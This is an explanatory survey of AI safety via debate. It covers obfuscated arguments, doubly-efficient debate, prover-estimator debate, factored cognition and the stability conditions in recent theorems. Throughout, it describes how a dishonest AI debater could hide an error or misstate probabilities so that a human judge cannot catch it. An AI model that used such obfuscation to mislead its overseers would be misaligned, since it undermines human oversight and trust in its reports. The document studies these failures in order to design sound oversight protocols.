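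The judge could also trust a long argument after learning that Bob would have found any flaw in it, as with the short proof of the primality test. But Alice would have to convince the judge of that, and she may not know it herself. In the comments on *Debate update*, a reader proposed that the honest debater answer an obfuscated argument by starting a debate about whether it is obfuscated. Another commenter replied that an expert may be suspicious only because they have solved many similar problems and this approach feels messy. Debate is poor at checking this kind of knowledge because the expert can't lay it out in steps.

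Obfuscation may be possible in only a few subjects. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* observed that Alice has to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps, which is easy with factors but may often be hard. The commenter hoped that researchers could identify when this is possible.

### What each side has to spend

Obfuscation also removes the reduction in work that makes debate attractive. An AI system might solve a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which a person could check only after the system expanded it into 1,000 smaller ones. The full argument that a person could check would then have a million steps. In a debate, Alice writes her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, Alice expands it, and Bob picks one of the smaller steps for the judge, so Alice writes only 2,000 steps. But if one of the first 1,000 is wrong and neither debater knows which, Bob has to expand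 them all to be sure of finding it, which brings the total back to a million.

This loss has a counterpart in complexity theory. According to Barnes and Christiano, if debaters can only do polynomial-time work, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. For problems in MA, Alice can write out a proof that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can check. MA is much closer to NP, which a one-move debate can handle, than to PSPACE, the class in the 2018 theorem.

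Giving Bob more compute is sometimes enough. If Alice claims to have found the best plan but stopped looking early, Bob may find a better one by searching longer. Factoring is different because Bob can do an enormous amount of work and have nothing to show the judge until he finds a factor. Later protocols either make Alice write out the whole argument or let Bob win without finding the flaw.

Under the 2019–2020 rules, Alice can build an obfuscated argument during the debate, because she only has to expand the claims that Bob challenges. In a 20-round debate, the recipe from formal logic requires her to think of 20 statements. If Bob can't work out whether those statements are true, he has to find one false claim among more than a million.

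## Can the honest side win cheaply if the whole argument is written out?

An obfuscated argument works because Alice can leave most of her claims unexpanded. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, prevents this by making her write out every step.

The name refers to the fact that both the honest debater and the judge have to work efficiently. The honest debater should need little more compute than it would take to solve the task without having to convince anyone, even against an opponent with unlimited compute. The judge should answer a fixed number of questions however long the task is, whereas in the 2018 protocol the number of human judgments can grow polynomially with the task's length.

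### Instructions that call for judgment

The protocol starts from a set of instructions, M, that the debaters and the judge accept. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and run a particular statistical analysis on those trials.

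Some of this work is mechanical, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgment, so M queries the oracle. An AI system that carries out the instructions predicts what a person would answer. If M takes T steps, checking all the predictions could take up to T human judgments. Alice argues that M's final output is 1, or "yes", and Bob argues that it is 0.

### One step in a million

If people always give the same answer to the same question, the protocol has three moves:

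1. Alice writes a transcript with the result of every step of M, ending with the output.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks the step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Suppose M takes a million steps and its correct output is 0, but Alice's transcript ends in 1. Bob runs M himself and looks for the first entry where his transcript differs from hers. There must be one, because the final entries differ. Alice's earlier entries are all correct, so this one can't follow from them. Suppose it is step 618,204, where Alice recorded that a study has no clear flaw. A person now reads the relevant passage, say 1,250 characters (10,000 bits), and answers only whether the study has a clear flaw.

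| Participant | Work in the million-step debate |
|---|---|
| Honest Alice | Runs M once and writes a million one-bit results |
| Honest Bob | Runs M once, compares the results and names one step, which takes 20 bits |
| The judge's software | Fetches up to 10,000 bits, each with a 20-bit address |
| The person | Answers one question about 1,250 characters |
| A dishonest debater | No limit |

Without the debate, a person who spent one minute checking each step would need more than eight working years. If Alice is honest, every step passes the check.

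By the theorem for this protocol, the honest debaters run in O(T log T) time, meaning at most a constant multiple of T log T. The judge runs in O(*l* log T) time, where *l* is the length of a question to the oracle, and asks O(1) questions, a number that doesn't depend on T. The honest side always wins, so completeness is 1 and soundness is 0. The log T factor comes from keeping track of positions in the transcript.

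These figures hold only if the judge can skip most of the transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this as part of cross-examination, along with the right to question separate copies of a debater. They also give a protocol for a judge who reads everything the debaters write. It uses the halving method from 2018, with Alice stating the full contents of M's memory at each halfway point. The honest debaters again need O(T log T) time and the judge again asks O(1) questions, but the judge's running time is O(S log T), where S is the amount of memory M uses.

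For a million steps, halving takes about 20 rounds. The judge's software reads about 20,000 bits if M needs 1,000 bits of memory, and about 20 million if M needs a million. Bob reruns M from the states Alice gives him, for half as many steps each time, or about two million steps in all. So halving always took the debaters little compute when the computation itself was short. The 2018 theorem needed unlimited compute because it also covered computations of exponential length.

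### Why can't Alice hide the error?

In the debate about whether x is prime, Alice wrote "no factor here" beside intervals containing far too many numbers to test. She can't do this in doubly-efficient debate, because every entry has to be the result of a single step of M. If M tries every possible divisor, Alice has to write a line for each division. For RSA-2048 that is around 2¹⁰²⁴ lines, so she can't produce the transcript.

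M could instead run the quick test based on the remainder when 2 to the power x − 1 is divided by x, a test that x fails. For a number of this size, the test takes about 2,000 squarings, each followed by a division. To claim that x passes, Alice has to falsify at least one squaring or division, and Bob can find the false step by repeating the calculation.

An obfuscated argument takes much less work to write than to check. Here writing and checking take about the same effort, since Bob can find any error by doing the work that an honest Alice would have done. Extra compute might help a dishonest Alice choose a plausible place for the error, but it can't make a wrong step right.

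### When people disagree

Two people may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. In the 2024 conference version of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by sending each question to a person picked at random. This makes the oracle's answers random, and so M's output is random too. The correct answer to the original question is "yes" if M outputs 1 more than two thirds of the time, and "no" if it outputs 1 less than one third of the time.

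A transcript is no longer enough. For every question on which people are divided, Alice could record whichever answer suits her, and each entry would look plausible. The 2018 proposal had the same difficulty with noisy simulations, where a dishonest debater could choose the noise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve it by having the debaters toss a coin together. The debate has T rounds, and each round adds one entry:

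1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is 1, given the entries it depends on.
2. Copies of Alice and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops the whole-number part.
3. The new entry is 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob can stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability. The judge then puts the same question to many people and compares the share who say "yes" with Alice's figure.

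If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides it. Suppose Alice says that a person would find a clear flaw in a study with probability 0.75. She picks 0.9 and Bob picks 0.3, which add up to 1.2. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.2, which is below 0.75, so the entry is 1. As long as one of them picks at random, every result between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the other can't influence it. Alice can still lie about the probability, but Bob can have the judge test it. If close to three quarters of the people asked find a flaw, Alice wins.

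### The Lipschitz condition

The judge can't measure a probability exactly, so Alice can misstate each one slightly without being caught. Over a million steps, those errors could add up to a different answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that M is K-Lipschitz, which limits how much its output can change when the oracle changes. If two oracles differ by at most δ in the probability of a "yes" to any question, the probability that M outputs 1 must differ by less than K × δ. When K is small, many small errors change that probability only slightly. Every computation of T steps meets the condition for some K of order T, but a K that large is useless here.

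The 2024 version illustrates the condition with a survey of *n* people. Small errors hardly affect the average answer, but they can easily flip the XOR of the answers, which is 1 if the number of people who say "yes" is odd. Suppose 1,000 people would all say "no". If each has a 0.1% chance of saying "yes" by mistake, the XOR is 1 about 43% of the time. That change is 430 times as large as the change in each person's probability, so K is at least 430. If M instead reports the answer of one person picked at random, its output probability changes by only 0.1 percentage points, and K is about 1.

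A majority vote lies between these, and its K depends on how close the vote is. With 1,000 voters, K is about 3 if each is 80% likely to say "yes", but about 25 if each is almost equally likely to say "yes" or "no".

The protocol bases its tolerances on *d*, which is 150K rounded up. An honest debater estimates each probability to within 1/(8*d*), Bob stops the debate if Alice's figure is at least 1/(2*d*) from his own, and the judge rules against Alice if her figure is at least 1/(4*d*) from the human result. For K = 1, the tolerances are 1/1,200, 1/300 and 1/600. An honest Alice almost always passes because her error and the judge's together stay below 1/600. If she is off by 1/200 or more, Bob and the judge almost always catch her. Smaller lies can succeed, but the Lipschitz condition keeps their combined effect on the final answer below 1/150.

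The theorem gives these costs:

| | Answers never vary | Answers vary at random |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's time | O(T log T) | O(K² T log T) |
| Judge's time | O(*l* log T) | O(K² + *l* log T) |
| Questions to people | O(1) | O(K²) |
| Completeness and soundness | 1 and 0 | 3/5 and 2/5 |

The amount of work grows with K² because a larger K requires more precise estimates, and halving the error of an estimate takes four times as many samples.

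### How large is the constant?

The number of questions can be very large even when it doesn't grow with T. In the paper's protocol, the judge tests a disputed probability by asking 192*d*² × ln 100 people the same question. That is about 20 million people for K = 1 and about two billion for K = 10. By comparison, asking one person about each step of the million-step task would take at most a million judgments.

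Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol saves human effort when K grows more slowly than the square root of T. With the paper's constants and K = 1, it saves effort only above about 20 million steps. The honest debaters do even more work than the human. For a million steps, each honest debater in the proof draws about 80 million simulated human answers per step, or 8 × 10¹³ in all.

Much of this comes from a generous safety margin. If *d* were 15K instead of 150K, the same proof would still give the honest side an advantage, with completeness of about 0.58 and soundness of 0.46. The judge would then need about 200,000 answers for K = 1. But a smaller constant wouldn't help with a close majority vote. With 1,000 voters, K² is already about 640, so testing a single answer would take nearly as many judgments as asking everyone.

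Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of this proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That version uses different constants, and they recommend trusting the Lean constants if in doubt.

### Solutions that are easier to check than to find

So far, both debaters have known from the start what M is supposed to do. But people often want an AI system to produce its own solution, such as a contract or a research plan. In that case, Alice begins by submitting a witness, which is a proposed solution plus any argument needed to support it. M is now the procedure for checking the witness, and the rest of the debate runs as before.

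In the caffeine example, the researcher could ask whether caffeine helps students learn and leave the plan to Alice. Her witness would be a plan with a justification for each part. M would check that every part of the justification is clearly correct and then carry out the plan. Some witness passes the check if the answer to a question is "yes", but none does if the answer is "no", so in that case Bob can find a faulty step in whatever Alice submits.

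In the theorem for fixed human answers, the judge's time is still O(*l* log T), with O(1) questions. The theorem gives the honest debaters' time as O(T), but its proof uses the bound from the protocol without a witness, which is O(T log T). For random answers, completeness, soundness and all the figures in the table stay the same.

These budgets assume that the honest debater already has the witness. They cover checking a seating plan for 200 wedding guests, but not finding one. If Alice correctly claims that a good plan exists but can't find it, she has nothing to submit and loses.

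### Is the second debater necessary?

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) argues that it may be unrealistic for debate to rely on two AI systems of equal ability, one of which has to be truthful. The objection about equal ability applies less to doubly-efficient debate, where the honest debater needs enough compute to run M but doesn't need to match its opponent. Chen and colleagues ask whether a single AI system could convince the judge.

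The honest side can't always win with little checking by the judge when a computation uses an oracle. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. If the output depends on every oracle answer being right, a judge with only one prover has to check them all. But Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the output stays the same when a small fraction ε of the answers are wrong, because the judge can then check a random sample. In their most efficient protocol, the number of questions is proportional to 1/ε, so a computation that tolerates errors in 1% of its answers needs some multiple of 100 questions. This protocol protects only against a dishonest prover that runs in polynomial time, but others in the paper protect against one with unlimited compute.

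They consider this robustness natural for human judgment, since a result means little if changing a few fallible answers would change it. Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer can also create it.

But some tasks can fail because of a single step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who gained power by placing a few phrases in laws he drafted for New York State, which the legislators who passed them didn't notice. If one passage in a million is harmful, a random check of 100 passages has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. If Bob understands the law as well as Moses did, he can read every passage and show the judge the harmful one. When human answers don't vary, doubly-efficient debate needs no robustness, because Bob can find even a single error.

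### The price of writing everything out

The theorems cover only computations that people could have checked by reading the whole transcript. The judge never reads it all, but Alice has to write it and Bob has to recompute it, so the computation each must do grows with its length. Both must also predict human answers very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption may overestimate what AI systems can do.

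One objection to debate is that some AI reasoning can't be broken into steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* answers the strongest form of this objection with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the conjecture that a standard computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, a version of the reasoning that people can check should be at most polynomially longer than the AI system's own. That can still be far too long to write out. If each of a million steps takes a person another million steps to verify, Alice has to write a trillion steps, even though the judge checks only one.

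This could easily happen with language models. During training, a model may learn a rule of thumb that solves a problem in a few steps, while the evidence for the rule is spread across the entire training data. An argument that people could check in full might be as long as that data. Li and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, write that doubly-efficient debate handles debaters with limited compute but solves a narrower class of problems than the 2018 protocol.

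Alice could avoid most of this work by expanding only the step that Bob disputes, but that would make obfuscated arguments possible again. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to show that Alice is claiming knowledge she doesn't have. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether an interval contains a factor of the product. If she says "no" as confidently as before, he can reveal the factor in that interval and win.

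For this to work, Bob has to make a problem he can solve but Alice can't distinguish from the real one. He can do this with factoring, but not with certain puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, where producing a typical puzzle together with its solution is as hard as solving one. A commenter pointed out that the fresh copy of Alice could say "I don't know". One of the researchers replied that this answer would count against her only if the two problems were similarly hard, and that they did not know how to state that condition in a useful form.

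## Which questions break into parts that a judge can check?

Both the 2018 protocol and doubly-efficient debate must break the original question down to something small that a judge can settle. The proofs assume that a suitable breakdown exists and that the honest debater can use it. This assumption is plausible for counting primes, but less so for deciding whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre.

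### A rule and a tree

Li and colleagues define a decomposition in two parts. The first is a fixed rule, which they call a one-step aggregator, that takes a claim, *q* subclaims and a yes or no for each subclaim, and returns a yes or no for the claim. If the answers to the subclaims are correct, the answer to the claim must be too. Everyone agrees on the rule before the debate starts.

Under the simplest rule, a claim is true if all its subclaims are true. Li and colleagues give a looser example, in which a researcher's statistical assumption counts as justified if a majority of the papers in the field are correct and support it, with one subclaim for each paper. The rule may also reject a valid breakdown that people would find hard to verify, and a debater who proposes a rejected breakdown loses.

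The second part is a tree with the original question at the top. Each claim has *q* subclaims below it, and this continues for *d* levels. The oracle can answer each claim at the bottom, called a leaf, with one query. A tree of width *q* and depth *d* has *q*^*d* leaves, but the debaters write only the parts they need as they go.

With 99 subclaims per claim and three levels, the tree has 970,299 leaves. An honest Alice splits one claim at each level and answers its 99 subclaims, so she gives only 297 answers below the top. But she has to know whether a paper is correct without working through all the subclaims beneath that claim.

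### Halving any computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a tree exists for a very broad class of questions. The correct answer, whether yes or no, must have a proof that an algorithm can check in T steps with the help of human judgment. Alice's top claim is that all T steps of this check are right. She splits it into two subclaims, one for each half of the steps, and keeps halving until every claim is about a single step. The tree has width 2 and depth log₂ T, and its rule is that a claim is true exactly when both of its subclaims are true.

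Since nobody writes out the whole transcript, Alice might describe it differently in different branches. Prover-estimator debate therefore gets the disputed entries from a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the rest of the debate.

This tree shows only that a computation ran correctly. A neural network that reads medical scans performs a long list of additions and multiplications, so halving gives a tree for the claim that the network labels a scan as showing a tumour. It gives a tree for the claim that the patient has a tumour only if the judge already accepts that the labels are reliable.

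### Having a tree and being able to use it

Li and colleagues' theorem about an honest Alice requires that a suitable tree exists, that Alice can work out the subclaims below any claim in it, and that she can answer every claim in it correctly. They call the last condition solvability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it A-provability and define it over a distribution of questions. The same debater must answer every claim in the tree correctly for all but a small fraction of those questions.

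RSA-2048, which nobody has factored, shows how the conditions come apart. An honest Alice says that it is not prime, which she knows from the quick remainder test. She could try to support this in three ways:

- She could name a factor, and the judge would do one division. Such a factor exists, and Alice can tell at once whether any given number divides RSA-2048. But she can't write the subclaim, because she doesn't know the factor.
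- She could split the possible factors into intervals and say which of them contain one. Writing the intervals is easy, but she can't answer the questions about them. Intervals that help a dishonest Alice hide an error are useless to an honest one.
- She could write out the remainder test, with a proof that every prime passes it. She can write each step and answer every question about it.

Some true answers can't be broken into parts that a judge can check. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski imagines that Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and that no evidence of this survives. "Fish" is then the correct answer to the question of what Plato ate that day, but no argument of any length connects it to something a judge can check.

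| Claim and argument | Does a tree exist? | Can Alice find it? | Can she answer every part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plato ate fish | No | – | – |
| RSA-2048 is not prime: name a factor | Yes | No | Yes |
| RSA-2048 is not prime: search intervals | Yes | Yes | No |
| RSA-2048 is not prime: remainder test | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Alice needs only one tree that meets all the conditions, so she can still win the debate about RSA-2048. As for Plato, the researcher Rohin Shah replied in the comments on Demski's essay that the honest answer is that nobody can know. An honest debater can defend that answer by challenging the opponent to do better. Debate then tests what the debaters' knowledge supports, which may differ from what is true.

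A limit on depth can also leave some questions without a checkable tree, and Shah thinks any fixed limit presumably would. Without a limit, however, a dishonest debater might never reach a leaf. Demski imagines an opponent who says that 2 + 2 is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. This opponent keeps splitting its own argument into further steps of the same kind instead of disputing a step of the honest argument. The protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues and of Li and colleagues prevent this by letting only Alice break up claims and by sending the dispute to the judge after *d* levels.

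### Who has to find the breakdown?

Factored cognition is the idea that people can answer hard questions by combining answers to easier ones. Shah distinguishes two versions. In the strong version, a person can either answer any question directly or break it into suitable subquestions. In the weak version, a suitable tree of subquestions exists and a person can verify each part of it, but may be unable to come up with it.

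Debate needs only the weak version, because the debaters do the searching. Amplification, a related method in which a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to an AI system, needs the strong version. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, worries that some tasks may need flashes of insight that a tree of people consulting each other can't reproduce. This is less of a problem for debate, because a debater can reach an answer by a flash of insight as long as it can then find an argument for it that a person can follow.

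Barnes and Christiano doubt that every question can be broken into parts a judge can check. They suggest that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning through steps and by generalizing from data, and that debate checks only the first. In their view, experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could support to that level with an argument a layperson could check in reasonable time. The reason to trust an expert's concepts may be the expert's long experience of using them.

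Suppose a mechanic listens to an engine and says that a bearing is about to fail. She has heard thousands of engines, and this one sounds like those that failed soon afterward. She can state the resemblance as a subclaim, but the judge can't hear the resemblance. She might instead offer her record, such as 180 correct predictions out of 200. The judge can check a record only for questions whose answers eventually become known, and debate is meant for questions where nobody can supply the answer.

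The extended Church–Turing thesis gives a partial reply, since it implies that any reasoning has a checkable version that is at most polynomially longer. But this only supports the claim that a tree exists. Barnes and Christiano point out that a model may have learned concepts that give it the answer without helping it find errors in an argument a person could follow. The model would then fail the solvability condition even though it knew the answer to the original question. For such cases, they suggest using approaches such as "learning the prior" to look for reasons to trust what models learn from data, rather than using debate to verify each answer.

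### Complicated truths

In Hubinger's description of debate, the first debater can defend any position and will learn to choose the one most likely to win. He argues that a true position may lose if some positions are harder to defend for reasons unrelated to their truth. For example, an argument with more parts may be harder to defend even when it is correct.

Solvability shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest Alice answers each subclaim correctly 99% of the time, and her errors are independent. She has a 95% chance of getting five subclaims right, but only a 67% chance of getting 40 right. An opponent who can spot her errors will beat the longer argument about a third of the time, even though its conclusion is true. Under the same assumption, she would need an error rate of no more than about one in 100 million per claim to have a 99% chance of answering every claim in a tree of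 a million correctly.

Hubinger suggests that careful protocol design, including cross-examination, might help. Cross-examination holds a dishonest opponent to one meaning of each word, but it wouldn't help Alice if she has got a subclaim wrong.

### Can debate do without the tree?

Demski proposes a different foundation for debate, starting from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that if an outcome violates people's values, someone can explain to them why. Demski calls an explanation that defeats a proposal a defeater. He then assumes that a bad defeater also has a defeater, so every bad argument, at any stage, has a flaw that someone can explain. Debaters then only need to find good objections, rather than build a tree from the question down to checkable facts.

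In his version, the judge assesses each statement as a debater makes it, assuming that nobody will refute it. A debater who seems to refute the previous statement gains 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes gets 0. In his example, a person asks what to do with a $100 note. One AI system recommends a kitten. A second objects that the person may have to move to a home that doesn't allow pets, and recommends doughnuts for colleagues instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues avoid sugar, and the second concedes.

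The larger penalty is meant to discourage false objections. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of stopping after each statement, and an honest opponent can refute any lie. A false objection gains 1 point immediately, and the opponent gets to refute it 90% of the time. If the penalty for being refuted were only 1 point, a false objection would earn 0.1 points on average, but with a penalty of 2 points it loses 0.8.

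But the same penalty can discourage honest objections. If the liar gets to reply and can find a convincing false answer more than half the time, an honest objection loses points on average, so the honest debater does better to concede and leave the lie unchallenged. If every statement, true or false, has a convincing reply, the debaters can't tell honest play from dishonest play by its results. Shah argued that in this case no scoring rule based on the judge's opinions could make honesty the only equilibrium.

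So Demski's argument needs a further assumption about convincing dishonest replies. Shah suggested assuming that debaters can't always find one. Demski would prefer to assume only that, during training, convincing dishonest replies are harder to find than honest ones, even if they always exist. He later acknowledged that it would be hard to become confident in this assumption, and that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring to zero-sum scoring.

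Another commenter pointed out that when a debater describes a flaw, the judge must also be able to see that the description fits the argument. A mistake in a long proof may be easy to describe to someone who can't tell whether the proof contains it. Demski also expects less from this kind of debate than the 2018 theorem implies. He makes a case only for answers that a short argument can support, as in NP, and is unsure about the larger class PSPACE.

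### Research, law and policy

The theoretical papers use real subjects mainly as illustrations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention empirical science and legal argument as fields where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence to reach conclusions, and Li and colleagues use a social science project. Neither paper tests whether real disputes in these fields break into trees.

Physics puzzles give some evidence about smaller questions. In an honest argument about icebergs that Barnes and Christiano published, the debater had the right answer, but their first attempt at a tree didn't work. They had written more than 20 claims, and only one branch had reached a leaf. If the judge had ruled on another branch, the debater would probably have lost because they had no suitable Wikipedia quotation. To fix this, they would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on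 the iceberg.

In fact-checking, *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) breaks numerical claims into search queries using documents in which professional fact-checkers justified their verdicts. New claims don't have such documents yet, so the researchers propose training a smaller language model to write the queries from the claim alone. The benchmark suggests that real claims can be broken up, at least by someone who has already seen how they were settled. But the queries are meant to collect evidence, and correct answers to them may not settle the claim.

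Law sometimes provides the kind of rule the definition requires. To win a negligence case, a claimant usually has to show all three of the following: that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused harm. But deciding whether someone took reasonable care requires a judgment about the whole situation, which may not break down further. With a congestion charge, people disagree about the rule itself. Two people could accept the same forecasts for traffic, air quality and shop takings and still reach opposite conclusions, because they weigh those effects differently. A debate could test the forecasts, but the formal definition requires everyone to agree beforehand on how the answers combine.

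## Can the honest side win without finding the flaw?

In the 2018 protocol, an honest Bob has to know which of Alice's subclaims is false. In doubly-efficient debate, he can always find out, but only because Alice has written down every step. Prover-estimator debate drops both requirements. Alice expands one claim at a time, and Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true. He doesn't have to say where the error is, and if he can't tell the subclaims apart, he can give them all the same probability.

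Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the protocol in June 2025. Their proof contained an error, and the corrected version of July 2026 has a new definition of stability, simpler scoring and different numbers in its theorems.

### Bets in place of objections

Alice, the prover, opens by answering the question yes or no, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. The protocol then draws yes or no at random using Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.

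Each of the next *d* rounds concerns one claim, to which Bob has already given a probability:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. They cover combinations of answers, so he can say that two subclaims are each 90% likely to be true but that at least one of them is certainly true.
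3. The protocol draws an answer to every subclaim from Bob's probabilities, and the agreed rule turns those answers into a 1 (true) or a 0 (false) for the claim. Alice gains or loses in proportion to the gap between this result and Bob's earlier probability. She gains if the gap is in the direction she named.
4. Alice picks the subclaim for the next round.

After the last split, the oracle answers the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses by the gap between that answer and Bob's probability. The game is zero-sum, and a person has to judge only that final claim.

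Suppose Bob gave a claim a 40% probability and Alice said this was too low. She gains 0.6 times the round's points if the drawn answers make the claim true, and loses 0.4 times those points if they make it false. When Bob's probabilities for the subclaims also make the claim true 40% of the time, her gains and losses average out to zero. She can expect to gain points from this step only if Bob has contradicted himself and she has correctly said whether his probability for the claim was too low or too high.

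### A bug that nobody finds

Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but they are hard to locate, and whoever wrote it probably doesn't know where they are either.

To simplify, suppose the function has 100 steps and Alice claims that every step is correct. Both debaters know that exactly one is wrong, but neither knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to name a step, and his guess would be right 1 time in 100.

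In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives Alice's claim a probability of 0. When she splits it into 100 subclaims, he says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This agrees with his first estimate, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. Bob has given each subclaim a probability of 99%, and Alice must bet on one of them. If she says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages zero. If she says that it is too high, the gains and losses are reversed and the average is still zero.

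An honest Bob could have said the same thing under the older rules, but the judge couldn't act on it. Under the new rules, it is a bet that Alice can't beat, but only because she doesn't know where the bug is. If she did, she could pick the faulty step, say that 99% was too high and gain 0.99 for exposing her own lie. Bob therefore has to account for whatever Alice knows, and in the proof he does this by consulting copies of her.

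### How small errors add up

A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a sound argument. Suppose all 100 steps are right, and Bob again says that exactly one is wrong. Alice picks any step, says that 99% is too low, and gains only 0.01 from the oracle's answer, even though Bob was completely wrong about her main claim.

Bob gets away with this because errors of 1% in the subclaims are enough to overturn the conclusion. Stability measures how much errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. A step of an argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion flips with probability at most ρε when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument. The claim that 100 steps are all correct has a ρ of 100. Li and colleagues call the same quantity fractional block sensitivity.

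Suppose that a claim counts as true if at least two of its three subclaims are true, and that all three are. Bob wants to flip the conclusion as often as possible while making each subclaim wrong only 10% of the time. The conclusion flips only when at least two subclaims are wrong, so he should never make just one wrong. Instead, he makes exactly two wrong at a time, choosing each of the three possible pairs 5% of the time. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so it is wrong 10% of the time, while the conclusion is wrong 15% of the time.

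He can't do better, because the three error rates add up to 30 percentage points and each flip takes two errors. The conclusion can therefore flip at most 15% of the time, so ρ is 1.5. If the three errors were independent, it would flip only 2.8% of the time, but stability has to cover the worst case.

The value of ρ depends on the true answers as well as on the rule. If one of the three subclaims is false, an error on either of the other two flips the majority, and ρ rises to 2. If all three subclaims are true and any one of them would establish the claim, all three answers must be wrong to flip the result, and ρ is only 1.

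### Why do the rewards grow?

The points available grow by a factor of ρ each round. For ρ = 1.5 and four rounds of splitting, the opening reward is 0.13, the four rounds are worth 0.20, 0.30, 0.44 and 0.67, and the oracle's answer is worth 1.

A debate with only one split is enough to see why. Alice claims that a code change makes a website faster, and everyone agrees to accept this if at least two of three benchmark tests show it. All three do. The opening is worth 0.44, the split 0.67 and the oracle's answer 1. Alice says that the claim is true, always says that Bob's probabilities are too low, and picks the subclaim on which he is furthest from the truth. These are her average rewards:

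| Bob's probabilities | Opening | Split | Oracle | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the claim, 100% for each test | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 40% for the claim, 100% for each test | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 40% for the claim, 60% for each test | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

In the second row, Bob lies about the claim and then tells the truth about the tests, so Alice catches the contradiction. In the third row, he stays consistent by saying that two of the three tests fail together 60% of the time. This reduces his error from 60 percentage points on the claim to 40 on each test, but the oracle then exposes the error. Both lies reduce Alice's opening reward by 0.27, and Bob later loses 0.40.

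If every stage were worth one point, an honest Bob would concede 1 point to Alice and the consistent liar only 0.8. Lying would then be the better strategy, because the liar's error shrinks as the debate proceeds. Stability lets the error shrink by at most a factor of ρ per round, and the growing rewards offset exactly that factor. The completeness proof adds up the same terms over *d* rounds and shows that any error in Bob's opening estimate leaves him worse off than honesty would.

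### What Theorem 6.1 guarantees

The completeness half of the theorem requires that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in her own decomposition (solvability) and that every step is ρ-stable. She can then earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), averaged over the protocol's random draws, whatever Bob does and however much compute he has. For ρ = 1.5 and *d* = 4, that is 1/1.5⁵, or about 0.13. Each condition may fail on a small share of questions. If each fails on 1%, the guarantee covers at least 98%.

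The size of this reward matters because training has to detect it. If each claim has three subclaims, a tree with four levels has 81 leaves. If Bob picked subclaims at random under the older rules, he would catch a single hidden error in one of every 81 debates on average, which gives honesty an advantage of about 0.012. The new protocol's advantage of 0.13 is roughly ten times as large.

But the reward falls quickly as arguments become more fragile or deeper. It is about 0.001 for ρ = 4 and four levels, and 0.0002 for ρ = 1.5 and 20 levels. The reward is especially low for the general method of halving a computation. Each step of that method requires both halves to be right, so ρ is 2. A computation of about a million steps has 20 levels, and Alice's guaranteed reward is one in two million. Checking a single step at random would do slightly better.

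The soundness half requires neither solvability nor stability. Alice may split her claim in a fragile way, into subclaims that nobody can answer, and Bob still has a good reply. For every strategy Alice might use and every margin η, there is a Bob who keeps her average total below

(the share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

If Alice always lies, she therefore earns less than η. This is why Brown-Cohen and Irving say the stability assumption is "required for usefulness, but not for safety".

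Developers can also use the formula to get a lower bound on Alice's accuracy from her average score. If ρ = 1.5, *d* = 4 and η = 0.001, and Alice averages 0.125 against a Bob as good as the one in the theorem, she must be answering at least 94% of the questions correctly. An average of 0.05 would guarantee only 37%. Such a low score might mean that she lies a lot, or that she is honest but many of her arguments are unstable.

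A single debate is much less informative. In the example of the giant function, a lying Alice who always bets that 99% is too low comes out slightly ahead in 99 debates out of 100. Her one large loss cancels all those gains, so only the average shows that lying doesn't help her. Soundness is also an average over questions. Bob's probabilities have to be right on average for each group of claims that Alice can distinguish from the others, but he may be badly wrong about a particular claim within a group.

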